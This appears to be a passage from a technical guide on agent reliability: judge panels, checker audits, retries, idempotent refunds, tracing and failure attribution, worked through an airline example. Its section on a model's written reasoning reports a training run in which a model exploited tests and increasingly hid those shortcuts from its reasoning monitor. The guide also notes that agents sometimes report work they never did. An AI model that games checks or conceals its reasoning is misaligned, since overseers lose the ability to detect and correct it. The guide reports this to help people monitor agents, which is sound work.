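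Shared errors also limit the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

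independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so judges may do better on clearer questions.

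*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product data. The panel was worth only 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a second judge should come from a different family. After the first few judges, money is probably better spent on another kind of check.

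### Auditing a checker against human labels

To measure a checker's accuracy, the builder has people label a sample of results as right or wrong and compares their labels with the checker's verdicts. Overall agreement can be misleading, because if 95% of the results are right, a checker that accepts everything agrees with the labels 95% of the time but catches no errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore measures a checker separately on results that people have verified as right and on those they have verified as wrong.

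Wrong results are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. The builder can instead sample separately from the results the checker flagged and those it accepted. For example, after a judge has examined 10,000 replies from the airline agent, staff might label 200 that it flagged and 200 that it accepted.

| Judge's verdict | Replies | Labelled | Labelled wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
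| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 120 | 300 |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 190 |

The judge caught an estimated 300 of 490 wrong replies, a catch rate of 61%. It also flagged 200 of about 9,510 correct replies, a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The catch rate estimate depends on the four errors found in 200 labelled accepted replies. With so few errors, the true error rate among accepted replies could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 80%. Labelling more accepted replies would narrow that range the most.

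*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes the common practice of labelling a convenient set of cases without justifying its size. Even Leni's catch rate of 8 in 40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 35%. The same labels can later correct a failure rate measured by the judge, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats them as essential for this.

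At least two people should label each result without seeing the checker's verdict. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) had only one human rating for each response, so when the person and the judge disagreed, there was no way to tell which was wrong. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow norms of research integrity, three people each labelled 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five types of prompt. GPT-5.5 as a judge agreed with their majority in 90.8% of valid cases. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so a judge that accepts everything would score 0. GPT-5.5's kappa was 0.86.

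In that audit, people agreed least with each other and with the judges on prompts that hid their purpose. An airline should likewise calculate separate rates for forbidden cancellations, refunds and ordinary questions, since a judge that works well on ordinary questions may miss most wrong refunds.

The audit should also cover repairs. Staff can compare each flagged reply before and after the agent revised it. The fix rate is the share of wrong replies that the revision corrected, and the breakage rate is the share of correct replies that it made wrong. If the builder changes the judge's prompt in response to the audit, the new version needs a fresh set of labels.

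## Retrying, revising and voting

When a check rejects a result, the harness can discard it and try again, or return it to the model with a note on what is wrong. The harness can also request several answers from the start and use the most common one. All three methods use extra model calls to get a better result, and each leaves some kinds of error uncorrected.

### Voting

To vote, the harness sends the same request several times in separate conversations, groups the answers that match, and uses the answer from the largest group. Suppose the answers are independent and, in the worst case, all the wrong ones match. A vote among five answers is then right 94% of the time if each answer has a 0.8 probability of being right, but only 32% of the time if that probability is 0.4.

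Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes but reinforces those the model makes most of the time. Of the two earlier systems with 80% accuracy, the one that solves each task 80% of the time would rise to 94%, while the one that always fails the same 20% of tasks would stay at 80%, at five times the cost.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. The airline's harness could hold a vote on whether a ticket is refundable, but not easily on how to word a sympathetic reply, because two such replies rarely match word for word. The vote has to come before any tool call runs, so that five proposals for a refund lead to one refund.

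### The ceiling on retrying

In a retry loop, the model produces an answer and a check accepts or rejects it. The harness starts over after each rejection and returns the first accepted answer. If the check accepted every right answer and no wrong ones, the chance of success within k attempts would be pass@k, which approaches 100% as k grows. Real checks accept some wrong answers, so the success rate stays below 100% no matter how many attempts are allowed.

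Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the check accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate w. An attempt can end in three ways:

- the check accepts a right answer, with probability pt
- the check accepts a wrong answer, with probability (1 − p)w
- the check rejects the answer, with probability r = 1 − pt − (1 − p)w

To finish with a right answer on the second attempt, the loop needs one rejection first, so the probability is r × pt. For the third attempt it is r² × pt. With unlimited attempts, the probability of finishing with a right answer is

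pt(1 + r + r² + …) = pt / (1 − r) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)w)

With p = 0.5, t = 0.95 and w = 0.2, this comes to 83%.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | No answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 76.3% | 16.1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| Unlimited | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% |

Each extra attempt turns some of the rejections into accepted answers, with the same ratio of right to wrong as the answers accepted on the first attempt. With five attempts instead of one, the airline would send out more right answers but also more wrong ones.

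Rejecting more wrong answers raises the ceiling much more than accepting more right ones. Accepting every right answer would raise the ceiling to only 83%, while cutting the share of wrong answers accepted from 20% to 5% would raise it to 95%.

The formula also assumes every task is equally hard. Suppose the model gets half of the tasks right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, and 83% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are still right. But most rejections come from the hard tasks, and each retry adds another chance that the check will accept a wrong answer. With unlimited retries, 98% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones end with a right answer, for an average of 66%. The hard tasks use about three-quarters of the attempts. If the model can't do a task at all, the loop runs until the check accepts a wrong answer.

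With a limit of three attempts, the check accepts an answer for 81% of these tasks, and 74% of those answers are right. The other 19% of tasks can go to staff.

Retrying helps even less with errors the check doesn't cover. If a checker never tests the purchase date, a wrong date won't trigger a retry, however many attempts the harness allows.

### Whether models can correct themselves

In a revision, the model gets its first answer back with feedback and writes a new version. This can fix an error that a fresh attempt would repeat, because the feedback gives the model information it lacked before.

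Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can give itself useful feedback. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, criticize it and rewrite it. Across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and speeding up code, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but they barely changed on mathematics. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short note after a failed attempt and read it before the next one. GPT-4 solved 91% of a set of short programming problems with this method, compared with 80% without it. The agent could also run its code against tests, so it did not rely only on its own judgment.

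Huang, Chen and colleagues replied in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that gains in reasoning depended on outside information. When GPT-3.5 revised its answers to school mathematics problems and stopped once an answer matched the answer key, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, two rounds of revision lowered its accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. The more accurate model lost more, as the checked-step formula would suggest.

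The two sides had mostly tested different kinds of task. A critique can improve a piece of dialogue by adding something the draft left out, but it can't fix a calculation if the model doesn't detect the error. Huang and colleagues also showed that some of the gains from revision came from a vague first prompt. On one of Self-Refine's writing tasks, they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt and got better results than revision had.

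Reasoning models have since begun to correct themselves while producing an answer. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui planted the same errors either in a model's own partial answer or in the user's message. Models without reasoning training often corrected an error in the user's message but continued past the same error in their own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. Reasoning models learn to make such corrections because their training rewards a correct final answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that they were much less likely to build on their own earlier errors.

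Lu and colleagues found in their tests of self-checking that a separate request to check the answer adds little to this. Outside information still helps. If the airline agent has misread a purchase date, sending it the date from the database will probably work better than asking whether it is sure.

### Repairing missed instructions

Revision can also fix a reply that ignores some of the prompt's instructions. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call this Instruction Boosting in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They tested it on 538 requests, each with up to ten instructions that a program could check, using five open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

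The simplest version has a judge model list the broken instructions and then asks the model to rewrite the reply. The version that worked best generates five rewrites and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. With ten instructions, it raised the share that Llama-3.3-70B followed from 66% to 70%. The largest gain for any model was 7 percentage points, with two instructions.

The judge was right only 73% of the time about whether a reply followed an instruction. When programs chose among the five rewrites instead, the rate of following instructions rose to 75%, so more accurate checking roughly doubled the gain. Builders can write such programs for rules about length, format or required words. Even with the best rewrite chosen, this model still failed 25% of the time.

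Rewriting a draft worked better than generating five new replies to the original request, though it cost slightly more. Telling the model why an instruction had failed made the results slightly worse, which surprised Elder and colleagues. With ten instructions, rewriting also caused up to seven of the 538 replies to stop addressing the user's question.

### A million steps without an error

The clearest success for voting is on a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost never with many more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues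 (2025) completed a puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake, using a relatively small model without reasoning.

Their system makes a separate model call for each move and gives the model only the information needed for that move. It collects answers until one has k more votes than any other, applies that move, and goes on to the next. If the model gives the right move with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right move wins with probability

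1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that gets 99% of single moves right, the lead required makes an enormous difference over the whole puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

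Reaching a lead of four votes takes only about 4.1 votes per move on average, because the model's answers for the same move rarely differ. That still adds up to about 4.3 million model calls.

The system also discards malformed answers instead of repairing them. Meyerson and colleagues argue that when a model gets the format wrong, its reasoning may be wrong too.

The method depends on the errors being mostly random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides some evidence that errors on tasks like this are random. It gave models an explicit procedure for a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels. Accuracy fell on longer sequences in a way that fitted small random errors accumulating, which suggests that the models had not suddenly lost the ability to reason.

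Few business tasks meet the other conditions. Someone has to define the steps in advance, and at every step the right answer must be at least as likely as any wrong one. If the airline agent misunderstands the cancellation policy, most of its votes will go to the same wrong action. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test how reliably models carry out long procedures.

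### Loops for long tasks

A task such as building an app takes many hours and doesn't come with a list of steps. In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Anthropic describes two ways its coding agents failed at such tasks. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Others, starting with a fresh context, saw that much of the work was already done and declared the project finished.

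Anthropic's remedy was to have the first agent write a detailed list of features, all marked as failing. Each later agent started with a fresh context, read the list and a progress file, worked on one feature, tested it and saved the code with a note for the next agent. A general version of this loop looks like this:

```
while unfinished steps remain:
    if money or time spent > limit:
        save progress and hand over to staff

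    step = next unfinished step
    result = run agent on step, with a fresh context and saved notes

    if the check accepts result:
        mark step as done and save the result
    else:
        save a short note on what failed
        if step has failed 3 times:
            save progress and hand over to staff
```

A fresh context keeps old mistakes from influencing the next attempt, and it costs less. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens and each attempt adds 5,000. The model reads 100,000 tokens in total if it makes five attempts in one conversation, but only 50,000 if each attempt starts in a fresh one. The note on what failed is there to keep the next agent from repeating the same approach.

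*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps similar notes while playing unfamiliar games. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with a few moves at a time. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that remain available after its context fills up. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics processor. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so we can't tell from the score how much the files contributed.

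An agent may also ignore an accurate record of its progress. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, simulated projects such as buying from a supplier, where the agent had to perform each step once unless the user asked for it again. Users sometimes mentioned a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it. In one run, the agent noted that an insurance certificate was marked as done on the checklist, then ordered it again. The table gives results for the open-weight model Qwen3-235B with reasoning turned off.

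| What the agent received | Projects completed without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction at each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instructions, and a gate that blocked wrong steps | 98% |

The program that kept the record for both the instructions and the gate counted a step as done only when it had a receipt, not when the agent claimed to have finished. With reasoning turned on, the last two setups no longer differed significantly. In another test, the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when a task was due. There, a gate that enforced another model's judgment, which could be wrong, made a smaller agent do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

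A limit on attempts doesn't catch every loop that has stopped making progress. An agent can keep changing its code while the same tests fail, or look up the same booking ten times between other steps. The harness can compare each tool call and its result with earlier ones, and stop the run when they repeat. It can also stop the run if the number of failing tests hasn't fallen after several attempts. Both rules are guesses about progress, so a builder should test them on saved runs that eventually succeeded and count how many they would have stopped too early.

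### One model with scores of 70.3% and 100%

The way a harness preserves earlier work can change a score by about 30 points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, also lists the 100% in its official *Results*.

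In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations so that the model can continue from the summary. The model therefore had the same abilities both times but started each move with different information about what it had already worked out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses these definitions of the two setups for all results on the test.

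ARC Prize has published a more detailed comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup was both better and cheaper at every level of reasoning, including these three:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

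The last row suggests that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation, since the gap was largest when the model was set not to reason. Access to more of the earlier conversation may also have helped.

OpenAI had reported the same problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, but ARC Prize later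 found a similar effect in its own tests.

ARC Prize keeps the standard setup so that people can compare models from different companies under equal conditions. A builder who wants to know how well a product will work should test the setup the product will use. The games are also more clearly defined than most work, with fixed rules and a definite goal.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

Retrying a draft only adds expense and delay, but retrying an action can perform it twice. Suppose the airline owes a customer $180 for a flight it cancelled. The agent calls the refund tool and the payment goes through, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The call times out, the harness calls the tool again, and the customer receives $360.

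An operation is safe to repeat if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Engineers call such an operation idempotent. Setting a booking's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, while paying $180 is not. The usual way to make a payment safe is to give it an identifier, called an idempotency key, and send the same key with every retry:

```
refund(key, booking, amount):

    if key is already stored:
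        if booking or amount differs from the stored request:
            return error
        return the stored result

    pay amount, and store key, request and result
    return result
```

The harness should create the key, since a language model might write a different one on each attempt. The harness can build the key from the booking and the reason for the refund, and save it before the first call. If the agent proposes a second refund for the same booking and reason later in the conversation, the payment service will recognize the key and won't pay again.

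Two calls with the same key might arrive at once, so the database has to reject the second. The payment and the stored key also have to succeed or fail together. This is harder when the money moves through an outside bank, because the airline's server might crash after the bank has paid but before the server has recorded the result. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends saving the intended action and its identifier before acting, so that a replacement process can find the unfinished action and retry it with the same identifier. The outside service must then return the earlier result or reach the same final state. Otherwise, someone must reconcile the records.

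If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can look for an existing refund before it tries again, but a lookup right after a timeout may miss a payment still in progress. For a large refund, passing an uncertain case to staff is safer than a second attempt.

The harness should also distinguish between errors. If the service is busy, the harness should wait and try again. If a booking doesn't exist, the agent needs a different booking number, and if a policy gate rejects an action, the agent should do something else. After a timeout, the action may or may not have happened, so the harness should retry only if the action is safe to repeat.

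Retries can also keep an overloaded service from recovering. If the agent, the harness and the tool's own software each make up to three attempts, one request can turn into 27 calls. Jarmak warns that unlimited retries add load just when a service has lost capacity. A builder can let only one layer retry, limit the total number of calls, and double the wait after each failure. Adding a random delay keeps thousands of waiting agents from retrying at the same moment.

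## Recording and inspecting intermediate steps

When a refund call times out, staff need to know whether the harness sent the request, whether the bank paid, and whether the harness saved the reply. The conversation transcript may show only an unanswered request. A trace can distinguish the three events if the harness records each one as it happens.

Traces also help when nothing has visibly broken. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed readily available information. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live system.

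### What a trace should hold

| Record | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The request and its arrival time | What the customer asked and which deadlines applied |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy | Whether a change caused the problem or has since fixed it |
| The full input to each model call, including retrieved documents | Whether the model had the facts it needed |
| Arguments and result of each tool call | Whether the tool or the model was wrong |
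| The database record before and after each write | What the agent actually changed |
| The verdict of each gate and checker | Whether a check missed the error or never ran |
| Time, tokens and cost of each step | Where a slow or expensive run spent its budget |

The harness should write these records itself, because agents sometimes report work they never did. As with refunds, it should save a record of each tool call before making the call. Jarmak warns that if the harness holds records in memory and saves them in batches, a crash can erase the records needed to explain it.

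### Nested records in a common format

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span includes the ID of the span that started it, so a program can rebuild the run as a tree. Timestamps alone are less dependable, since the clocks on two servers may be out of sync and put events in the wrong order.

The standard has conventions for generative AI that give common operations fixed names. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, lists them in its documentation. They include `invoke_agent` for an agent's run, `chat` for a model call, `retrieval` for a document search and `execute_tool` for a tool call. A short run of the airline agent could look like this:

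```
invoke_agent airline_support            5.0 s   $0.006
    1  execute_tool look_up_booking     0.3 s
    2  chat                             1.8 s   $0.002
    3  retrieval cancellation_policy    0.2 s
    4  execute_tool hours_between       0.1 s
    5  chat                             2.6 s   $0.004
```

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), recent versions added a record for evaluation results, a span for retrieval and a count of reasoning tokens. They also stopped recording every message as a separate event, which had made long conversations hard to query. In April 2026, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development", so field names can change, and a builder should save the version of the conventions with each trace.

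The standard names let different monitoring tools read the same trace, but they don't make a run repeatable. Jarmak points out that the conventions don't require enough information to reconstruct a system's state. The airline has to add its own fields for the booking before and after a write, the policy version and the payment identifier.

### A wrong refusal in five steps

Suppose a customer buys a basic fare for $420 at 21:40 on 5 June 2026 and asks to cancel it at 10:00 the next morning. Only 12 hours and 20 minutes have passed, so the policy allows the cancellation, but the agent refuses.

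In this version of the agent, the harness runs the first four steps in a fixed order. It calls the model at step 2 to extract the details from the booking record, and again at step 5 to decide what to do.

| Step | Result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up booking | Basic fare, $420, bought 05/06/2026 21:40 | Correct; the airline writes the day first |
| 2. Extract details | Bought on 6 May 2026 at 21:40 | Wrong; the model read the month first |
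| 3. Retrieve policy | Basic fares can be cancelled within 24 hours | Correct |
| 4. Calculate ticket's age | 732 hours | Correct arithmetic on the wrong date |
| 5. Decide and reply | Polite refusal that cites the 24-hour rule | Follows from steps 3 and 4 |

Nothing raises an error, and the cancellation gate never runs because the agent never proposes a cancellation. A judge model given only the conversation would probably approve the reply, which is polite and quotes the right rule.

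### Finding the first wrong step

To find the error, staff can start at the wrong reply and work backward, checking whether each step's result was right given its inputs. The refusal was right for a ticket 732 hours old, and the calculation was right for a ticket bought on 6 May. But the extraction turned 05/06/2026 into 6 May, when the airline's format means 5 June. The booking record was correct, so the search stops at step 2.

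A replay can then confirm that this error caused the refusal. The harness restores the saved state after step 1, replaces the extracted date with 5 June and runs the remaining steps. It can reuse the policy document, which doesn't depend on the date, but has to recalculate the ticket's age. The replay must use a copy of the database, because the agent may now cancel the booking and issue a refund. Jarmak also recommends storing the new steps as a separate branch, so that nobody later mistakes a mixture of the two runs for a real run.

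This procedure matches Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition of a decisive error in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, turns a failed run into a successful one. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that claiming an error caused a failure requires running the corrected version.

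One replay isn't enough when the model samples its output. If the agent cancels the ticket in all 20 replays with the corrected date and refuses in all 20 with the wrong one, that is strong evidence that the date decided the outcome. Staff should also repeat step 2 unchanged to see how often the model misreads the date. If it does so in 6 of 20 attempts, rerunning the whole request once would probably succeed, and staff might wrongly dismiss the complaint.

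The case then becomes a test. It needs the booking record, the customer's request, a clock fixed at 10:00 on 6 June, and the correct final state, which is a cancelled booking and one refund of $420. A smaller test can check only that step 2 returns 5 June. The builder should include several of the 132 dates in a 365-day year that become a different valid date when someone swaps the day and month, because a test set with only dates such as 25 June would not have exposed the problem.

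The best place for the repair may be a different step from the one that went wrong. The builder could tell the model that the airline writes the day first, but could also have the lookup tool return "2026-06-05" or have code extract the date so that the model doesn't have to interpret it.

### How well people and models locate errors

Real traces are harder to read than this one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems with several cooperating agents for their 2025 benchmark, Who&When. Three experts spent a combined 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

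The researchers then had language models do the same job in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

Some of those failures were hard to locate because the logs contained only the agents' outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with full inputs and system details. They asked a model that could search the trace to name the step at which failure became inevitable, and measured the effect of removing some of that information.

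| Information available | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 17% |
| Outputs and system details | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 23% |
| Full trace | 30% |
| Full trace, with the ability to replay | 33% |

Recording inputs therefore helped much more than replaying did, although a replay can still confirm a suspicion. These figures also assume that the model has the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with a full trace was 26%.

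Longer runs have lower scores. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In one, a travel-planning agent treated a nightly room price as the total for two nights. A later step corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the room price wrong. Half of the errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run.

The best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of these runs. The researchers' own method found it in 24.1% and came within five steps of the labelled error in 37.4%. It retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions to tell a new error from an inherited one. All of these results used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might do better. With the same model, the existing methods scored 30% to 36% on the shorter Who&When logs, but the tasks also differed, so length may not explain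 the whole gap.

When two people labelled the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the final test. A model's score of 24% is low, but the disagreement between people suggests that even a perfect score may not mean much.

Some disagreement about which step caused a failure comes from different definitions of the cause. Suppose the airline adds a checker after step 2 to verify extracted dates, and the checker wrongly accepts 6 May. Under LongRCA Bench's rules, step 2 is the cause because it introduced an error that no later step corrected. Chen and colleagues would identify the checker as the cause because the run could have recovered until the checker failed. Both answers help a builder, who may need to fix both steps.

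Precise checks can narrow the search. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a language model writes conditions that a correct run should satisfy. The system tests every step against these conditions and gives the results to a judge model. In the airline example, one condition could be that the extracted purchase date equals the date in the booking system. A program can test that exactly, and a mismatch would point to step 2.

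### Requiring evidence before an action

The harness can also use the trace while the agent is still working. Xu, Li and colleagues built ECLoop to stop coding agents from changing code before they have read enough of it (*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, 2026).

At the start of a task, a language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, and lists what the agent should examine before each kind of change. For example, the agent may have to read every function that calls the one it wants to edit. A program turns these requirements into testable conditions and drops any it can't test. It then checks the conditions against the commands the agent has run and their output, so the agent can't satisfy a condition by claiming to have read a file.

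ECLoop shows the agent a running list of what is missing. If the agent tries to edit or submit code too early, ECLoop holds the action and lists the unmet conditions. After three holds on the same target, ECLoop lets the action through to prevent an endless loop and records what was still missing.

The researchers tested ECLoop with two models and two harnesses on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with hidden tests.

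| Harness and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

The agents also used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens, probably because they spent less time pursuing bad changes. By contrast, having the agent review and revise its finished work lowered the success rate by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 points for MiniMax-M2.5.

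A smaller test on 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini compared advice with enforcement. The full system, which used both, solved 68 tasks. When it showed the agent the missing evidence but never held an action, it solved 58. When it held actions but didn't show the running list, it solved 63. With only 100 tasks, the difference between 58 and 63 could be chance.

ECLoop can show that an agent has seen the evidence, but not that the agent understood it. Requiring the airline agent to look up a booking before refusing a cancellation would not have prevented the wrong refusal, because the agent did look it up. The model that writes the conditions also does the work, so it may overlook the same thing twice. SWE-bench Verified has fairly clear bug reports, and vaguer ones would probably produce worse conditions.

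### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness can save that text where the provider makes it available. If the model had written "bought on 6 May, a month ago" at step 2, a reader would have spotted the mistake immediately. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that a model given an agent's reasoning can detect far more attempts to exploit tests than one given only its actions and outputs. The monitoring model can be weaker than the agent.

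But the model generates its reasoning, whereas the harness records tool calls as they happen, so the reasoning can omit what drove the result. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. An auditor who relied only on the reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

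The model mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. According to further results from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, because in a comparable run where it could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. The run behind these percentages was small and did not contribute to any released model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 itself.

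A builder usually can't know whether something similar happened while a provider trained its model. Some of a model's reasoning may also never be written out as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

The airline should therefore store the model's written reasoning in a separate field, use it to suggest what went wrong, and test those ideas by checking the tool calls or replaying the run. The purchase date may have decided the outcome even if the reasoning never mentions it.

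### What recording costs

Storage is usually the smallest cost. Suppose a run makes ten model calls with a 10,000-token prompt, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. Saving the full input for every call takes 145,000 tokens per run, or roughly 580 kilobytes. At 200 requests a day, that is about 42 gigabytes a year. If the harness saves each version of the prompt once and then only the new text, the total falls to about 3 gigabytes. A service with millions of users would need this reduction much more than the airline does.

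Keeping only the runs that raised an error would also save space, but it would discard the wrong refusal, which the airline might not learn about until the customer complains a week later. It is safer to keep every trace for a limited time, such as 30 days, and to keep those under investigation longer.

Privacy is harder to manage because a trace of a cancellation can contain a name, payment details and details of a relative's illness. Jarmak warns that the identifiers linking records can also reveal relationships between people and their actions, and that a central store gives whoever controls it a great deal of power to observe others. Before it starts collecting traces, the airline has to decide who may read them, what to remove from them and when to delete them.

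The results from Seeing the Whole Elephant suggest that removing too much from traces makes them less useful. The harness can replace each name with a consistent code and drop card numbers, but keep the fare and purchase date. Teams often keep tests longer than the traces they came from, so a test based on a real complaint should use an invented customer.

Review time is likely to cost the most. The Who&When experts needed 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, an agent that handles 200 requests a day would require almost an hour of daily review if it failed on 1% of them, and about four and a half hours if it failed on 5%. Staff can reduce this time by grouping failures that look alike and investigating one or two from each group, though similar refusals may have different causes.

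## Monitoring a system in live use

A trace helps staff explain a known failure, while monitoring helps them find unreported failures and tell whether these are becoming more common. Staff track a few measures of real outcomes, score a sample of runs and compare the failure rate with a threshold. Before release, the airline decides who can stop the agent or restore an earlier version.

### What speed and error codes miss

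Ordinary software monitoring tracks response times, error codes and cost. In these figures, the wrong refusal caused by a misread date would look like a correct run.

Some faults even improve those figures. Vinay lists cost-saving measures that can lower accuracy without triggering an alert, such as cutting off long inputs, falling back to a weaker model and reusing stored answers too freely. All of them tend to make a system cheaper and faster. Vinay adds that users notice the decline long before monitoring systems do. The airline still needs to track speed and errors to detect outages, but it has to measure outcomes as well.

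### Choosing outcome measures

The airline already has records that show some of the agent's mistakes.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and cancellations that staff reverse | Wrong actions that somebody noticed | Wrong refusals, which leave nothing to reverse |
| Complaints and repeated requests | Wrong refusals and false promises | Mistakes in the customer's favour |
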